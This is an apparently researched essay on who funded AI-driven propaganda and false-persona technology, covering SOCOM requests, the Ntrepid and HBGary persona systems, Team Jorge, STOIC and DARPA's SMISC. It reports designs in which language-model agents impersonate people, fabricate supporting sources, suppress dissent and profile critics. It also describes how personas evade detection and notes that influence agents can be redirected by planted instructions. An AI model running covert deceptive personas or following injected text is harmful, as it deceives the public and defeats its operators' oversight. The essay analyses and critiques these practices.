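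That result illustrates why the reply about clicks is only partly convincing. The same kind of training can optimize for whatever the developer measures, whether that is a click, a purchase or an answer to an opinion poll. A government that wanted to change beliefs could keep most of the commercial method and replace the measure. It would then have to collect the new data itself, which is slow and expensive when the audience lives in a hostile country. Experiments on political persuasion measure opinions directly, so they are a better guide than clicks to how much the training would achieve.

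False identities are harder for the commercial view to explain, because most advertisers have little reason to pay for software that runs hundreds of invented people. A defender of the view can reply that false identities rely largely on ordinary technology. The models that write advertisements can also write a persona's posts, and even the US Air Force's 2010 notice about persona software named some commercial products.

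Private operators also make money from false accounts. According to a leaked report from 2021, whose reliability is uncertain, most people who ran troll farms (operations that post through false accounts) did it for profit rather than politics. They posted whatever attracted the most attention, which was often misleading or divisive. Such a business could buy many of the same tools as a propaganda department.

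But these buyers are much poorer than the companies behind the $1.3 trillion advertising market, and their needs differ from those of ordinary advertisers. A troll farm that earns money from attention can replace a banned account with a new one, while an intelligence agency may need a false persona to survive for years. The large platforms have an interest in preventing such personas from surviving, and Facebook removes networks of false accounts when it finds them. For this one capability, the richest commercial buyers are paying for the opposite of what a covert operation needs, so their spending is poor evidence that it would have been developed just as soon without state demand.

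## The view that armed forces must automate influence because rivals do

William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, defends military interest in AI propaganda as necessary. Marcellino told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large influence campaigns with AI, and that groups tied to the Chinese state have designed systems for "public opinion warfare". Countering them, Marcellino said, "likely requires AI at-scale responses."

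An army would have this reason to deploy automated influence even if it took every component from the advertising industry.

Much of the argument depends on speed. US Special Operations Command, which leads much of the American military's influence work, wrote in 2025 that the online world moves too fast for its personnel to engage an audience adequately. Suppose a rival's software posts 10,000 different comments a day in one country's forums, and a soldier needs five minutes to read a comment and answer it:

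10,000 comments × 5 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours of work a day

That would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts, all able to write the local language well. A program could do it with a few supervisors.

### The case for going on the offensive

In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that the United States should do more than respond to its rivals, who already attack with AI while America underuses it for its own attacks. The essay also argues that commentators think too much about what a message should contain and too little about who should receive it and when.

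Yayboke would give that work to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Some agents would first identify the accounts that post regularly in the audience's online world, along with their platforms, topics and influence. Once people had checked these sources, other agents would collect new posts, verify and sort them, alert commanders to sudden shifts, and suggest a time and place for a message. They could also write the message. For example, if soldiers' families in one region began complaining about unpaid wages, the agents might detect the complaints within hours and propose a message about them while the families were still angry.

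Yayboke also argues that the United States should never use these tools at home, that people should be able to control them at several points, and that no message should encourage harm to civilians. But the essay adds that America "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who show no restraint themselves. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a data company that might benefit from the kind of work the essay recommends.

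Marcellino and Yayboke make different claims. A government has to buy automated persuasion if a rival's campaign does serious damage and nothing else can stop it. An unused chance to influence people inside Russia or China is a reason to consider buying it, but a government doesn't have to take every opportunity.

The best example of the damage comes from Niger. According to *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, Russian influence operations there began by 2020 and took advantage of the coup in 2023. They helped create the conditions in which Niger ended its military agreement with Washington, and the United States lost a base that had cost $280 million. The loss was real, but it is hard to know how much of it to blame on propaganda when a coup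 had just replaced the government. The methods FDD describes were also rather old-fashioned. The Russian foreign ministry set up a civil society group, which handed out Russian flags at protests. Even a large volume of automated comments might not have made much difference to that.

Rivals also use AI. Collins (2026), in *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation*, describes fake videos of a strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln and AI-made photographs of F-35 fighter jets, both from the conflict with Iran.

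### What Special Operations Command asked for

American interest in these tools predates the chatbots now central to the debate. In 2018, General Kenneth Tovo told senators that Special Operations Command had already fielded tools to track and potentially influence opinion on social media, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023).

General Richard Clarke, then head of the command, told an industry conference in May 2020 that information operations would need AI and machine learning to understand both the adversary and the population. Clarke had once spent 90% of his time in Afghanistan thinking about raids and fighting, but when he returned in 2019, commanders were spending about 60% of theirs on what the Taliban and the Afghan population were thinking and how American actions might change it (Defense One, 2020). In December 2020, he called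 AI incredibly effective at monitoring the information environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Special Operations Strives to Use the Power of Artificial Intelligence*.

Rivalry explains only some of the demand. The Cipher Brief's *A General's View of Future Information Wars* does quote Clarke's view that "great power competition is about influence". But in the Afghan example, commanders wanted to understand a population because it helped them fight a war, and they would probably have wanted software for that whatever China was doing.

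The requests became more specific in October 2022, when the command added a section on MISO, the military's psychological operations, to a technology wish list it had first published in 2020. In a February 2023 version, which appears in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023), the command asked for software to gather data from social and local media and use it to design influence operations. It also asked for a new generation of deepfakes to carry messages through unconventional channels, and for a way to take over people's internet-connected devices to learn which messages a local population might accept. The command wanted the listed technologies within five to seven years, and the MISO items were for use against "peer/near peer" opponents, meaning countries of roughly equal military strength.

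In 2024 the command added a request for convincing pictures of people who do not exist. The Intercept (2024) reported that the pictures had to be good enough for identity documents, and that the only use the command gave was gathering information from public online forums. The stated purpose was therefore spying, but an invented person admitted to a forum could also post opinions there.

The most ambitious request became public in August 2025. The command wanted a team of language models with specialised roles to increase the scale of its influence operations. One model might read a discussion, another decide how to respond, and a third write the reply. Together they would answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to cite in support of friendly arguments. A reader who checked the evidence for a claim might then find a page that the same system had written.

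The command also wanted to rehearse its campaigns by trying messages on simulated individuals and groups, and eventually on models of entire societies. A planner could release a rumour in the simulation, see which groups believed it, change the wording and try again. A model of a whole society would be much harder to build than a digital focus group, because it would also have to capture how people affect each other.

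This resembles what American journalists had reported about the Chinese company GoLaxy, so it fits Marcellino's account of a military trying to match a rival. That account explains less well why the command wanted the system to access the profiles, networks and systems of anyone trying to counter or discredit American messages, then use what it found to influence them. Those targets would include Russian propagandists, but also the researchers who exposed US Central Command's fake accounts in 2022.

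A spokesperson, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that all the command's AI operates under human oversight and decision-making, and that its online influence work does not target the American public. Human oversight is hard to reconcile with the argument that automation is needed for speed. If an officer must approve every reply, the system can work no faster than the officer can read. To keep the speed, oversight would have to mean approving a campaign's aims and rules in advance, which would leave the individual replies to the software.

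### What it bought

Public purchases look much more modest. Companies can respond to the wish list with short proposals called white papers. Slides from U.S. Special Operations Command (USSOCOM, 2025) show that a proposal goes through four reviews before an agreement and funding. Reviewers consider whether the proposal is relevant, whether the technology works, whether it deserves the money, and how to develop it. The invitation stays open until the end of 2030, according to a summary of an amendment (USSOCOM, 2024), so an item can stay on the list for years without anyone building it.

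No contract for the full system described in 2025 has become public. Such a contract might well be secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. Known purchases and trials do, however, suggest where routine spending goes.

Undated slides from USSOCOM show the budget of its MISO equipment programme rising from about $3.4 million in fiscal year 2022 to $8.5 million in 2023. Research and development rose from $3.17 million to $5.37 million, and procurement from $0.18 million to $3.09 million. The equipment consisted of a media production centre, printing gear, a new loudspeaker and a portable broadcasting system, much of which would have been familiar to a propagandist in 1970. However, these figures mostly predate the rush to buy language models, and other budget lines can also fund influence work.

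In 2018, U.S. Special Operations Command began funding a web operations centre that provides the regional commands' influence teams with buildings and technical support. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023) examined whether the centre meets those commands' needs, but the full report is classified. Another Pentagon office, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, included a category for influence in a call for research proposals, *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) 25S5000* (2025). That gives developers a second possible source of government money, though the call does not guarantee that any contract will be awarded.

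The clearest example of an influence tool that soldiers have used is Ghost Machine, which clones voices. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) reports that a soldier helped make it with off-the-shelf AI and that it ran on a gaming laptop. Instructors used it to teach psychological operations. In war, it could imitate enemy soldiers to encourage their comrades to desert or to lure them into a trap. Soldier Systems later described a rugged version being tested at an Army training centre, which by then could generate a broader range of AI media. There was also demand for such a tool higher up. The Sociable quotes a July 2025 RAND report on the need to clone voices, for instance to imitate a commander and persuade troops to surrender.

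Ghost Machine counts against the view that military demand must create military persuasion technology. The demand was military, since few advertisers need to impersonate an enemy colonel, but the technology was already on sale and soldiers only had to adapt it. The Army has since encouraged more such adaptation. *Modernizing Efforts* (Deppen, 2025) reports that members of its psychological operations units showed solutions they had devised for gaps in their own equipment at an innovation day at Fort Bragg in November 2025.

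Much of the other AI in special operations has little to do with persuasion. Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the units used generative AI "heavily" for tasks such as allocating resources and deploying forces. In October 2026 the command signed an agreement worth up to $7.5 million with Smack Technologies, a Texan start-up, for a prototype that helps commanders plan joint campaigns (Vincent, 2026, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*). The company builds the prototype mainly from small specialised models and uses other companies' large language models only in a narrow role.

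A military unit may not need a special contract to automate some of its propaganda. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded $200 million contracts to several frontier AI suppliers and stressed using commercially available products, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list*. An officer with access to a general model could ask it to translate a leaflet or draft fifty replies, within the supplier's terms, and no procurement record would mention influence. The public record would then understate the military's use of AI for persuasion, but military money would also be less likely to have created the capability.

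### Cognitive warfare and the State Department cable

American officers increasingly call this rivalry "cognitive warfare". One definition, published by Small Wars Journal (2026), focuses on decisions. Under it, each side tries to gain an advantage by shaping or disrupting how people on the other side perceive, judge and act. A campaign that made a population dislike America without changing how that population acts would have achieved little by this standard.

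In its defence act for 2026, Congress required the Secretary of War to define cognitive warfare by 31 March, relate it to existing doctrine, and assess the value of "narrative intelligence", the study of how stories form and spread in foreign countries. Nearly four months after the deadline, the Pentagon had published no definition, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026).

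Among military authors, Wasickanin (2026) writes in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* that the Army is modernising its psychological operations because adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States. The first 44 students graduated from the reformed training in April 2026. Lumbaca (2026) calls the human mind the battlefield of the future in *Cognitive Warfare to Dominate and Redefine Adversary Realities*, a monograph from the command's university press. In the December 2025 memo that restored the name "psychological operations", the Secretary of War hoped the old name would help revive "the warrior ethos" and did not mention AI.

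The missing definition affects the argument from necessity. Rushing, Hersch and Xu, two of whom work for the US Air Force or its academy, point out in *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) that existing approaches make it difficult to tell when either side has gained an advantage. If so, officers cannot be very sure that America is losing. They can count a rival's posts, fake videos and contracts, but these measure effort, and anyone who treats them as evidence of success will nearly always find a reason to buy more persuasion technology.

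Civilian policy has moved in the same direction. In late March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American embassies to counter foreign propaganda and coordinate with military psychological operations units. According to FDD, embassies have five goals: counter hostile narratives, widen access to information, expose what adversaries are doing, amplify local voices friendly to America, and tell "America's story". FDD welcomed the cable, partly because Congress had stopped funding the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that used to counter foreign information warfare.

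The cable also recommended the social media platform X. Raphael Satter, who read the cable for Reuters, reports that it endorsed Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, along with unspecified AI tools. The cable did not explain what the psychological operations units should contribute. These units have traditionally tried to sway enemy soldiers. In 2015, for example, the US military dropped tens of thousands of leaflets over Islamic State territory in Syria, and the leaflets carried a cartoon of recruits going into a meat grinder.

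Most of the cable concerns work done by people, such as finding allies, publishing corrections and talking to local influencers. It is good evidence that Washington wants to contest foreign propaganda everywhere, but it offers little evidence of a decision to automate that work. State Department officials had objected to the Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway. Now that the cable instructs diplomats to cooperate, they may object less often.

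Kate Klonick, a law professor, is more worried about the platform. In *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026), she writes that American social media companies used to resist governments that wanted to use them for official messages, and that the US government has now chosen one company as a partner. She also notes that embassies are to recruit influencers to spread American-funded messages in ways meant to feel local. If the audience doesn't know who is paying, this would be an influence operation in the full sense, even without AI.

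### What the critics dispute

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of these systems are "two sides of the same coin", so an army that bought the technology to answer adversaries could use it as they do. Unlike a missile interceptor, which is poorly suited to bombing a city, a program built to rebut a Russian rumour in Niger can be used against a Nigerien newspaper as soon as someone changes its instructions.

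Khlaaf also doubts that the agents are safe to use, because researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can easily redirect them. An influence agent has to read what strangers write, and any of them could plant text that the agent follows as an instruction. The agent might then reveal its sponsor or start arguing for the other side.

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, said that "AI tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective." Brooking said Russia has automated some of its influence work and the result is "not very good". Brooking also expects models to tell planners what they want to hear about countries that few Americans have studied. That would be a particular problem for the simulated societies, because a planner could test a poor message, get an encouraging answer and release the message with more confidence.

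These criticisms are somewhat in tension. The less effective AI propaganda is, the less Americans have to fear from their own government's use of it, but also the less reason they have to match Russia's. Brooking's view weakens the necessity argument more, because that argument requires rivals' campaigns to do real harm. It also allows for one kind of damage, since a campaign that persuades no one can still embarrass the government that ran it.

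Andrew Lohn judges automated influence by whom it targets, and is not much troubled by tricks on foreign soldiers. By that test Ghost Machine looks fairly harmless, but the 2025 request does not, because models of entire societies are of little use for fooling one garrison. In 2019 a senior Pentagon official called for amplifying private organisations and citizens who expose what America's competitors do, which is also a campaign aimed at the public.

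Other critics are concerned with trust. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, argued in 2023 that deepfakes cast doubt on all information, real or synthetic, and so erode the shared notions of truth that support democracy. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University worries that Americans will become more suspicious of what their own government tells them. If they are right, using these tools harms a democracy even when nobody catches it in a particular lie. A dictatorship that already controls its press probably has less to lose, so a democracy that matches its methods exactly could do itself more harm than good.

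### Would detection and exposure be enough?

Marcellino's phrase "AI at-scale responses" could mean software that argues back or software that finds an influence campaign and reveals who is behind it.

Answering each of the 10,000 comments in the earlier example takes a hundred people or a persuasive machine. But if analysts can show that all the comments came from one hidden operation, the platform can remove the accounts without anyone having to answer them. Meta and Twitter did this to the Central Command network in 2022. AI may be essential for finding such a network, especially when every comment is worded differently. The American government has long paid for detection work. DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on detecting deepfakes by 2018, and Special Operations Command looked for detection tools before it asked for deepfakes of its own.

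If a fake video shows an American aircraft carrier burning, the United States also needs to respond quickly, but it can do so truthfully and under its own name by releasing footage of the ship from that morning. Software could help to spot the fake, find the right footage and translate the statement within minutes. This is automation and, in a broad sense, persuasion, but it doesn't require invented people or a hidden sponsor.

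Detection depends on platforms that are willing to act, and by Klonick's account X dismantled most of the teams that used to look for state-linked campaigns. Special Operations Command has weakened this defence too. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the command had persuaded Twitter to let it run a network of sham accounts, against the company's rules. Exposure also does little inside Russia, China or Iran, where censors decide what people see. Yayboke's agents are meant for those countries. Reaching people there may be worthwhile, but it would not remove Russian posts in Niger.

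Some campaigns succeed because their audience already agrees. A Nigerien who resented the American base might not have cared that Russia had paid for the flags. Changing that person's mind would have taken persuasion and perhaps a change of policy. FDD recommends working with local allies and experts on each country, and warns that messages which seem manipulative can backfire. This advice is a reason to be wary of automating influence in cases where exposing a rival's campaign fails.

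The value of adding persuasion tools to a defence that already includes detection is roughly

harm × (1 − share that detection prevents) × share of the rest that persuasion prevents − cost of getting caught

Suppose a rival's campaign would do 100 units of harm, detection and exposure would prevent 60, and counter-persuasion would prevent a fifth of the remaining 40. The persuasion tools then prevent 8 units of harm, and they are worth having only if the expected harm from embarrassment, retaliation and lost trust is less than that. Without detection and exposure, they would prevent 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones, but better detection always makes the tools less necessary.

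Tailored influence needs personal data, so Robert Green, the independent researcher who wrote Small Wars Journal's essay on data, recommends making that data harder to steal, with better encryption, restrictions on bulk transfers abroad and stronger protection for children's records. He supports studying foreign narratives but wants the United States to defend its own people by making them more resilient, without copying its adversaries' tactics.

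A defender needs only some of the capabilities in the 2025 request. Software that reads online discussion is necessary, and software that drafts replies may be. Simulated societies might help to predict which rumours will spread, but they are more obviously useful for designing rumours. Profiling and influencing individual critics has almost nothing to do with stopping a Chinese or Russian campaign. Defensive need therefore best justifies the parts of the request that commercial monitoring and writing tools already nearly supply. The case for the parts that might take government money to invent has to rest on the advantages of attack.

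## Who paid first for software that runs false online identities

Persona management software is a good test of the view that states lead the development of persuasion technology, because few ordinary advertisers want hundreds of false identities. The public record of who paid for it begins on 22 June 2010, when an Air Force contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida published a notice headed "Persona Management Software".

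### What the Air Force asked for

The office issued the notice, numbered RTB220610, to find out which companies could supply the software. It wanted licences for 50 users with 10 personas each, 500 in all. According to Dark Reading, each persona needed a background, a history and an online presence that were technically, culturally and geographically consistent. The personas had to appear to come from nearly any part of the world, and one operator had to be able to run several from the same workstation without "sophisticated adversaries" noticing. Webster (2011) reported in *Air Force ordered software to manage army of fake virtual people* that the work would take place at MacDill, in Kabul and in Baghdad.

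Suppose an operator in Florida plays both a shopkeeper in Kabul and a student in Karachi. The shopkeeper's posts should come from an Afghan internet address that the student never uses. If somebody in Kabul mentions that morning's rain, the shopkeeper should know about it, so the Air Force wanted the software to show operators live local information. The Washington Times (2011) took this to mean the time, weather and news in the persona's supposed home.

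The persona software was only the first of six items. The others disguised the operators' connections:

- a private network that gave each user a new internet address every day and blended the user's traffic with that of outsiders
- fixed addresses for personas that had to look like the same person over time
- one anonymously rented server in the United States
- eight more servers abroad
- a remote virtual computer that the system deleted after each session

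For each of these five, the Air Force named a product from Anonymizer, a San Diego company, and added "or equal", which let other suppliers offer an equivalent. It named no product for the persona software itself, so it apparently had no standard product in mind for keeping track of 500 invented life histories.

Such a product may still have existed, even though the notice gives no brand name for it. The notice describes Anonymizer's fixed-address licence as a way for organisations to manage their "persistent online personas", so a product for part of the job was already on sale. The Air Force also seems to have expected something close to a finished product, since it gave companies only six days to respond, later extended to ten, and filed the request under general-purpose information technology equipment.

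### Where the disguise came from

Lance Cottrell founded Anonymizer in 1995, and the company sold ordinary people a way to browse the web anonymously. When Abraxas, a national security contractor, bought it in 2008, Abraxas's chief executive said that Anonymizer had been the first to bring such a service to market and had protected millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *Abraxas acquires Anonymizer, Inc*. The buyer may have exaggerated, but Anonymizer clearly had a large civilian business.

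Anonymizer also had government customers from early on. In a 2001 message to a cryptography mailing list, Cottrell wrote that the company had always served law enforcement, which used it to watch websites without alerting their owners: "Seeing 'fbi.gov' in the log files is a bit of a giveaway." By the time Abraxas bought the company, agencies were using Anonymizer to hide undercover investigations and counter-intelligence work, according to socalTECH's *Anonymizer Acquired By Abraxas* (2008). The CIA's investment arm, In-Q-Tel, also funded an anti-censorship tool made by SafeWeb, a competitor founded in 2000, when Anonymizer had been in business for about five years.

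Governments and private customers therefore paid for this part of the technology at the same time. The private customers may have made the product better for spies. If only soldiers use an anonymity service, anyone who recognizes its addresses knows that the user is a soldier. The Air Force wanted its operators' traffic mixed with that of many outsiders because this gave "excellent cover and powerful deniability". A government could not easily have bought that cover unless other people also wanted to use the service.

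It is less clear who first paid for the specialised products in the notice, such as the dedicated foreign servers. Abraxas mainly served the government, so government agencies may well have been the intended customers by 2010.

### The contract with Ntrepid

The notice led to a purchase. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, confirmed that a company called Ntrepid had won a $2,760,000 contract, according to Raw Story's *Military's persona software cost millions, used for classified social media activities* (2011). The command's spokesman, Commander Bill Speaks, said the Air Force wing at MacDill had only handled the contracting. A statement quoted in emptywheel's *Online Personas and Congress* confirms that the software was for Central Command.

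Ntrepid was a new company that former Abraxas employees had formed in October 2010. Cottrell was its chief technology officer, and it marketed Anonymizer. The contract thus went to people closely tied to the products that the Air Force had named.

If the contract bought exactly what the notice described, the price was

$2,760,000 ÷ (50 users × 10 personas) = $5,520 per persona

or $55,200 per operator. That would include the servers and the private network as well as the persona software. It would also be a price for the whole contract, so if the contract ran for three years, each persona cost $1,840 a year.

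The notice was probably for this contract, but that is not certain. Speaks told Raw Story that the contract was the one advertised on 22 June. *Revealed*, a Guardian report (Fielding and Cobain, 2011), also describes a contract for up to 50 controllers with up to 10 identities each, but these terms may come from the notice. Fielding and Cobain write that each controller was to have a server in the United States and others abroad, whereas the notice asks for one American server and eight foreign ones in total. The notice gives the quantity as "1 each", which a reader could easily take to mean one per person.

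*Persona Management Software* (Swartz, 2011), a request for Air Force records by the activist and programmer Aaron Swartz, lists a separate solicitation number, FA4814-10-T-0004, alongside that of the notice. The Air Force could have changed the number of licences between the notice and that solicitation. The "10" in the contract's own number, FA4814-10-C-0015, normally stands for the fiscal year in which the office assigned it, but fiscal year 2010 ended on 30 September, almost a month before Ntrepid's founding. The contract may have begun with another company, perhaps Abraxas, and moved to Ntrepid along with the staff. The winning proposal, which Swartz also requested, would show what the money was meant to buy. Until someone confirms the scope, $5,520 is only a rough guide.

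It also matters whether Central Command paid for development. Fielding and Cobain say that Ntrepid was to develop the service, while The Washington Times says the command had "recently bought" a program that troops were using. Both could be partly right, since Ntrepid may have added persona software to anonymity products it already sold. In that case, the government would have paid to turn privacy tools into a system for running invented people. That would be a real contribution, though $2.76 million is modest for software, servers and 50 licences.

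### How Central Command said it would use the personas

Fielding and Cobain link the contract to Operation Earnest Voice, a programme that began in Iraq as psychological warfare against al-Qaeda's online supporters. The programme had reportedly grown to $200 million, so the persona contract would have been about 1.4% of it. General David Petraeus, then head of Central Command, told senators in 2010 that the programme countered extremist propaganda and helped credible local voices be heard. The military news service DVIDS reported that he also wanted to expand it. The programme's link to the persona contract is probable, but Central Command did not confirm it.

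Some of the work was closer to spying than to propaganda. The Washington Times reported that troops used false identities to enter extremists' chat rooms and sometimes to spread disinformation there. An operator who just reads the messages persuades the other members only that the persona belongs there. Police and intelligence agencies had long needed cover identities, so the state's interest in personas seems older and broader than its interest in online persuasion.

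Speaks said the personas would write in languages such as Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, and never in English, because using the technology to address Americans would be unlawful. In a statement printed in Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet*, Speaks added that the command would not use the software on any US-based website, including Facebook and Twitter.

These were limits on how the software was used, and it could do more. The notice asked for personas that worked on ordinary social media platforms. Language is also an unreliable barrier, since many Americans read Arabic, and emptywheel questioned how operators would know whether they were talking to an American. By 2022, Meta and Twitter were removing a network of fake accounts that the same command had operated, although no one has shown that the network used Ntrepid's software.

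### What the HBGary emails revealed

The public might never have noticed the contract without a leak of emails from the security firm HBGary. The hacker group Anonymous, which is unrelated to Anonymizer, broke into the firm in early February 2011 and published the emails. Some described persona management software, and a blogger then found the Air Force notice on a public website.

HBGary's subsidiary, HBGary Federal, was on the website's list of interested vendors. Webster reported that five other companies were also listed, including Bunker Communications and Planmatrix. Ntrepid was not, but Speaks said that companies could compete without joining the list. The listed companies had not necessarily bid, so they were only potential rivals, and some may have had nothing to sell.

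Boing Boing's *HBGary's high-volume astroturfing technology and the Feds who requested it* (2011) reproduces HBGary Federal's plan for creating and running false personas. The company would open a pool of accounts under nicknames on Twitter, blogs and forums, and software would keep them active by reposting news and other people's messages. When an operator needed a persona with a realistic name, the company would create Facebook and LinkedIn profiles and link them to some of the older accounts, so that the new persona seemed to have been online for months. Each persona would have its own virtual machine or thumb drive, with all its accounts set up and visual reminders of its identity. The operator could also use hashtags and location check-ins to make the persona appear to be at a conference, and then introduce it to people who were really there.

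HBGary wrote in its document that "we custom developed" the virtual machines and thumb drives, which suggests that it had already built some for an earlier purpose. The document was a sales pitch, so HBGary may have exaggerated, and the published extracts don't name a customer. Boing Boing thought instead that HBGary had developed the software in response to the government's request. If so, the notice was a direct cause of new technology, even though another company won the contract.

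HBGary Federal also looked for private work. With two partner firms, Palantir and Berico, it drew up a plan to use a fake persona against critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. After the leak, Palantir and Berico disowned the plan and cut ties with HBGary Federal, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The HBGary Federal Scandal*. The pitch doesn't show that anyone paid, but within eight months of the Air Force notice, a contractor thought a corporate client might want much the same thing.

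In a short email, HBGary's owner, Greg Hoglund, called the Air Force's request "pretty sensitive" and wondered why it was in the public domain, according to Dark Reading. If someone in the business expected such requests to be secret, there were probably others that the public never saw. The US government wanted persona software by June 2010 at the latest, and it could have started paying for it years earlier.

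### From life stories to faces and phones

In 2010 the main danger to a false persona was that somebody would trace its connection or notice a gap in its history. By 2024 it also needed a convincing face. That year Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out some of the most secret American missions, requested fabricated internet users with "multiple expressions" and with sound as well as pictures. The Intercept suggests that the command may have wanted the selfie videos to get past identity checks on government websites. Nvidia's face generator was already five years old by then, so the state was not the first to pay for the faces.

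A newer project uses the word "personas" differently. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small businesses to design decoy devices that imitate the phones of people who do not exist, according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026). Phones constantly reveal their location and identity, so an enemy might guess that a raid is coming when 40 phones at a base suddenly go quiet. Each decoy would weigh less than two pounds and run at least two AI personas, later four or more, whose signals follow a believable daily routine. The final version should fool an advanced AI that looks for unusual behaviour.

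These personas are meant as camouflage, not to change anyone's beliefs, and the solicitation does not mention AI characters chatting on the phones. Counting the project as spending on persuasion would therefore overstate the state's share. Some of the technology might carry over, since a false person on social media is more convincing with a phone whose movements look like a daily commute. The solicitation also predicts civilian demand from companies that want to protect their staff from commercial spies.

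Unlike the 2010 notice, the solicitation offers money for research, then a prototype, then a finished product, so it is more likely to create something new. But it belongs to the same small-business research program as the Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied, where narrow specifications did little for innovation.

Governments can also get their messages seen without persona software. Lawfare describes a later Pentagon-linked campaign that got tens of millions of views through paid advertising on the major platforms, apparently without a network of fake accounts.

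### Private sellers and their clients

People were inventing supporters long before they had software for it. Happy Rockefeller, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote in *The HB Gary Email That Should Concern Us All* (2011) that public relations firms had been using fake people to promote products for some time, both online and in bars. The blogger gave no evidence, but the claim is easy to believe. One person can keep track of three false accounts from memory, so the demand for software begins when somebody wants hundreds.

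Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, sold software called AIMS that controlled more than 30,000 false online profiles, some of them with Amazon accounts and bitcoin wallets. Its leader, Tal Hanan, showed the software to undercover reporters posing as agents for an African client who wanted to delay an election. An international group of journalists led by the non-profit Forbidden Stories exposed Team Jorge in February 2023. Hanan said Team Jorge worked for intelligence agencies, political campaigns and private companies, and later denied any wrongdoing.

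A salesman's list of clients is poor evidence, but the journalists also traced the false profiles to campaigns in about 20 countries, most of which concerned commercial disputes. A businessman who wants to ruin a rival's reputation needs concealment as much as an army does. Such customers are a tiny part of the advertising market, but they apparently helped support a system with 60 times as many personas as the Air Force had requested.

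In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta both announced that they had removed accounts that STOIC, a private political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, had used to post comments about the war in Gaza under false identities. The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million, which the ministry denied. If the report is right, the demand came from a government, while the AI that wrote the comments was a general commercial model. China's GoLaxy, whose personas have also attracted attention, is a private company too, but that is weak evidence about who its customers are.

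Both Israeli firms became publicly known more than a decade after the Ntrepid contract, but they may have made their first sales long before they were exposed. Central Command is therefore the first known buyer of a complete persona management system, but may not have been the first. It probably made such systems available sooner by paying to combine parts that other companies were selling separately. It is unlikely to have sped them up by very long, because the parts were already for sale, HBGary Federal had a similar design within months, and private clients with something to hide were willing to pay for the result. A lead of many years would require earlier secret contracts, which Hoglund's surprise makes plausible but does not prove.

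## Who paid for models of audiences

An operator with 50 false identities still has to decide whom to approach and what to write. Advertisers make the same decisions, so methods for modelling audiences could have moved from commerce to the state or the other way. The public record on two DARPA programmes and the British contractor SCL Group is detailed enough to trace some of this movement.

### DARPA's social media programme

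Businesses were interested in online audiences before DARPA called for research on them. *Toward Emerging Topic Detection for Business Intelligence* (December 2010) described a way to predict which memes (here, distinctive phrases that pass from blog to blog) would spread to hundreds or thousands of posts. Glass and Colbaugh offered the method to companies that wanted to spot consumer trends early, although Colbaugh also worked at Sandia, a US national laboratory.

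Seven months later the agency invited proposals for SMISC, in DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011). It set four goals:

1. detect and track the spread of ideas and of deceptive messages
2. recognise persuasion campaigns across different sites
3. identify who is taking part in a campaign and why, and measure its effects
4. send messages to counter adversaries' influence operations

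Only the last goal requires the military to persuade anyone, and DARPA listed automated content generation and bots among the technologies relevant to it. In a later summary, DARPA wrote of countering deception with truthful information, but the original goal did not specify that the information had to be truthful. Some senior officers privately wanted to go further and look for ways to shape events in the Arab world through Twitter, Facebook or YouTube, according to AFP's *Pentagon looks to social media as new battlefield* (2011).

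DARPA planned to spend $42 million over about three years on its Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) programme, all from the Pentagon's basic research budget. In 2014 journalists traced about $19 million of spending, $8.9 million through IBM and $9.6 million through universities, according to Engadget's *DARPA funded studies to see how you use social networks*. The programme's manager, Rand Waltzman, put the final total at about $50 million over four years in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*. That is half the $100 million used in the 2021 comparison of advertising and propaganda budgets as the budget for a serious attempt at persuasive AI, and DARPA spread it over many topics.

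### Strangers who would pass a message on

The IBM money paid for the work closest to persuasion. In *Who Will Retweet This?* (2014), Lee, Mahmud and colleagues wanted software that could find strangers on Twitter who would retweet a message if asked. In June 2012 they created 17 accounts, nine for safety news around San Francisco and eight for news about bird flu. To make each account look genuine, they gave it 19 followers that they had also created. Using many accounts let them send only a few messages an hour from each, which looked more human and made Twitter less likely to suspend the accounts for spam.

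Their system then sent one message each to 3,761 people, with a link to a real news article and a request to retweet it. About 2.8% of the people who got safety news retweeted it, and 8.4% of those who got bird flu news did.

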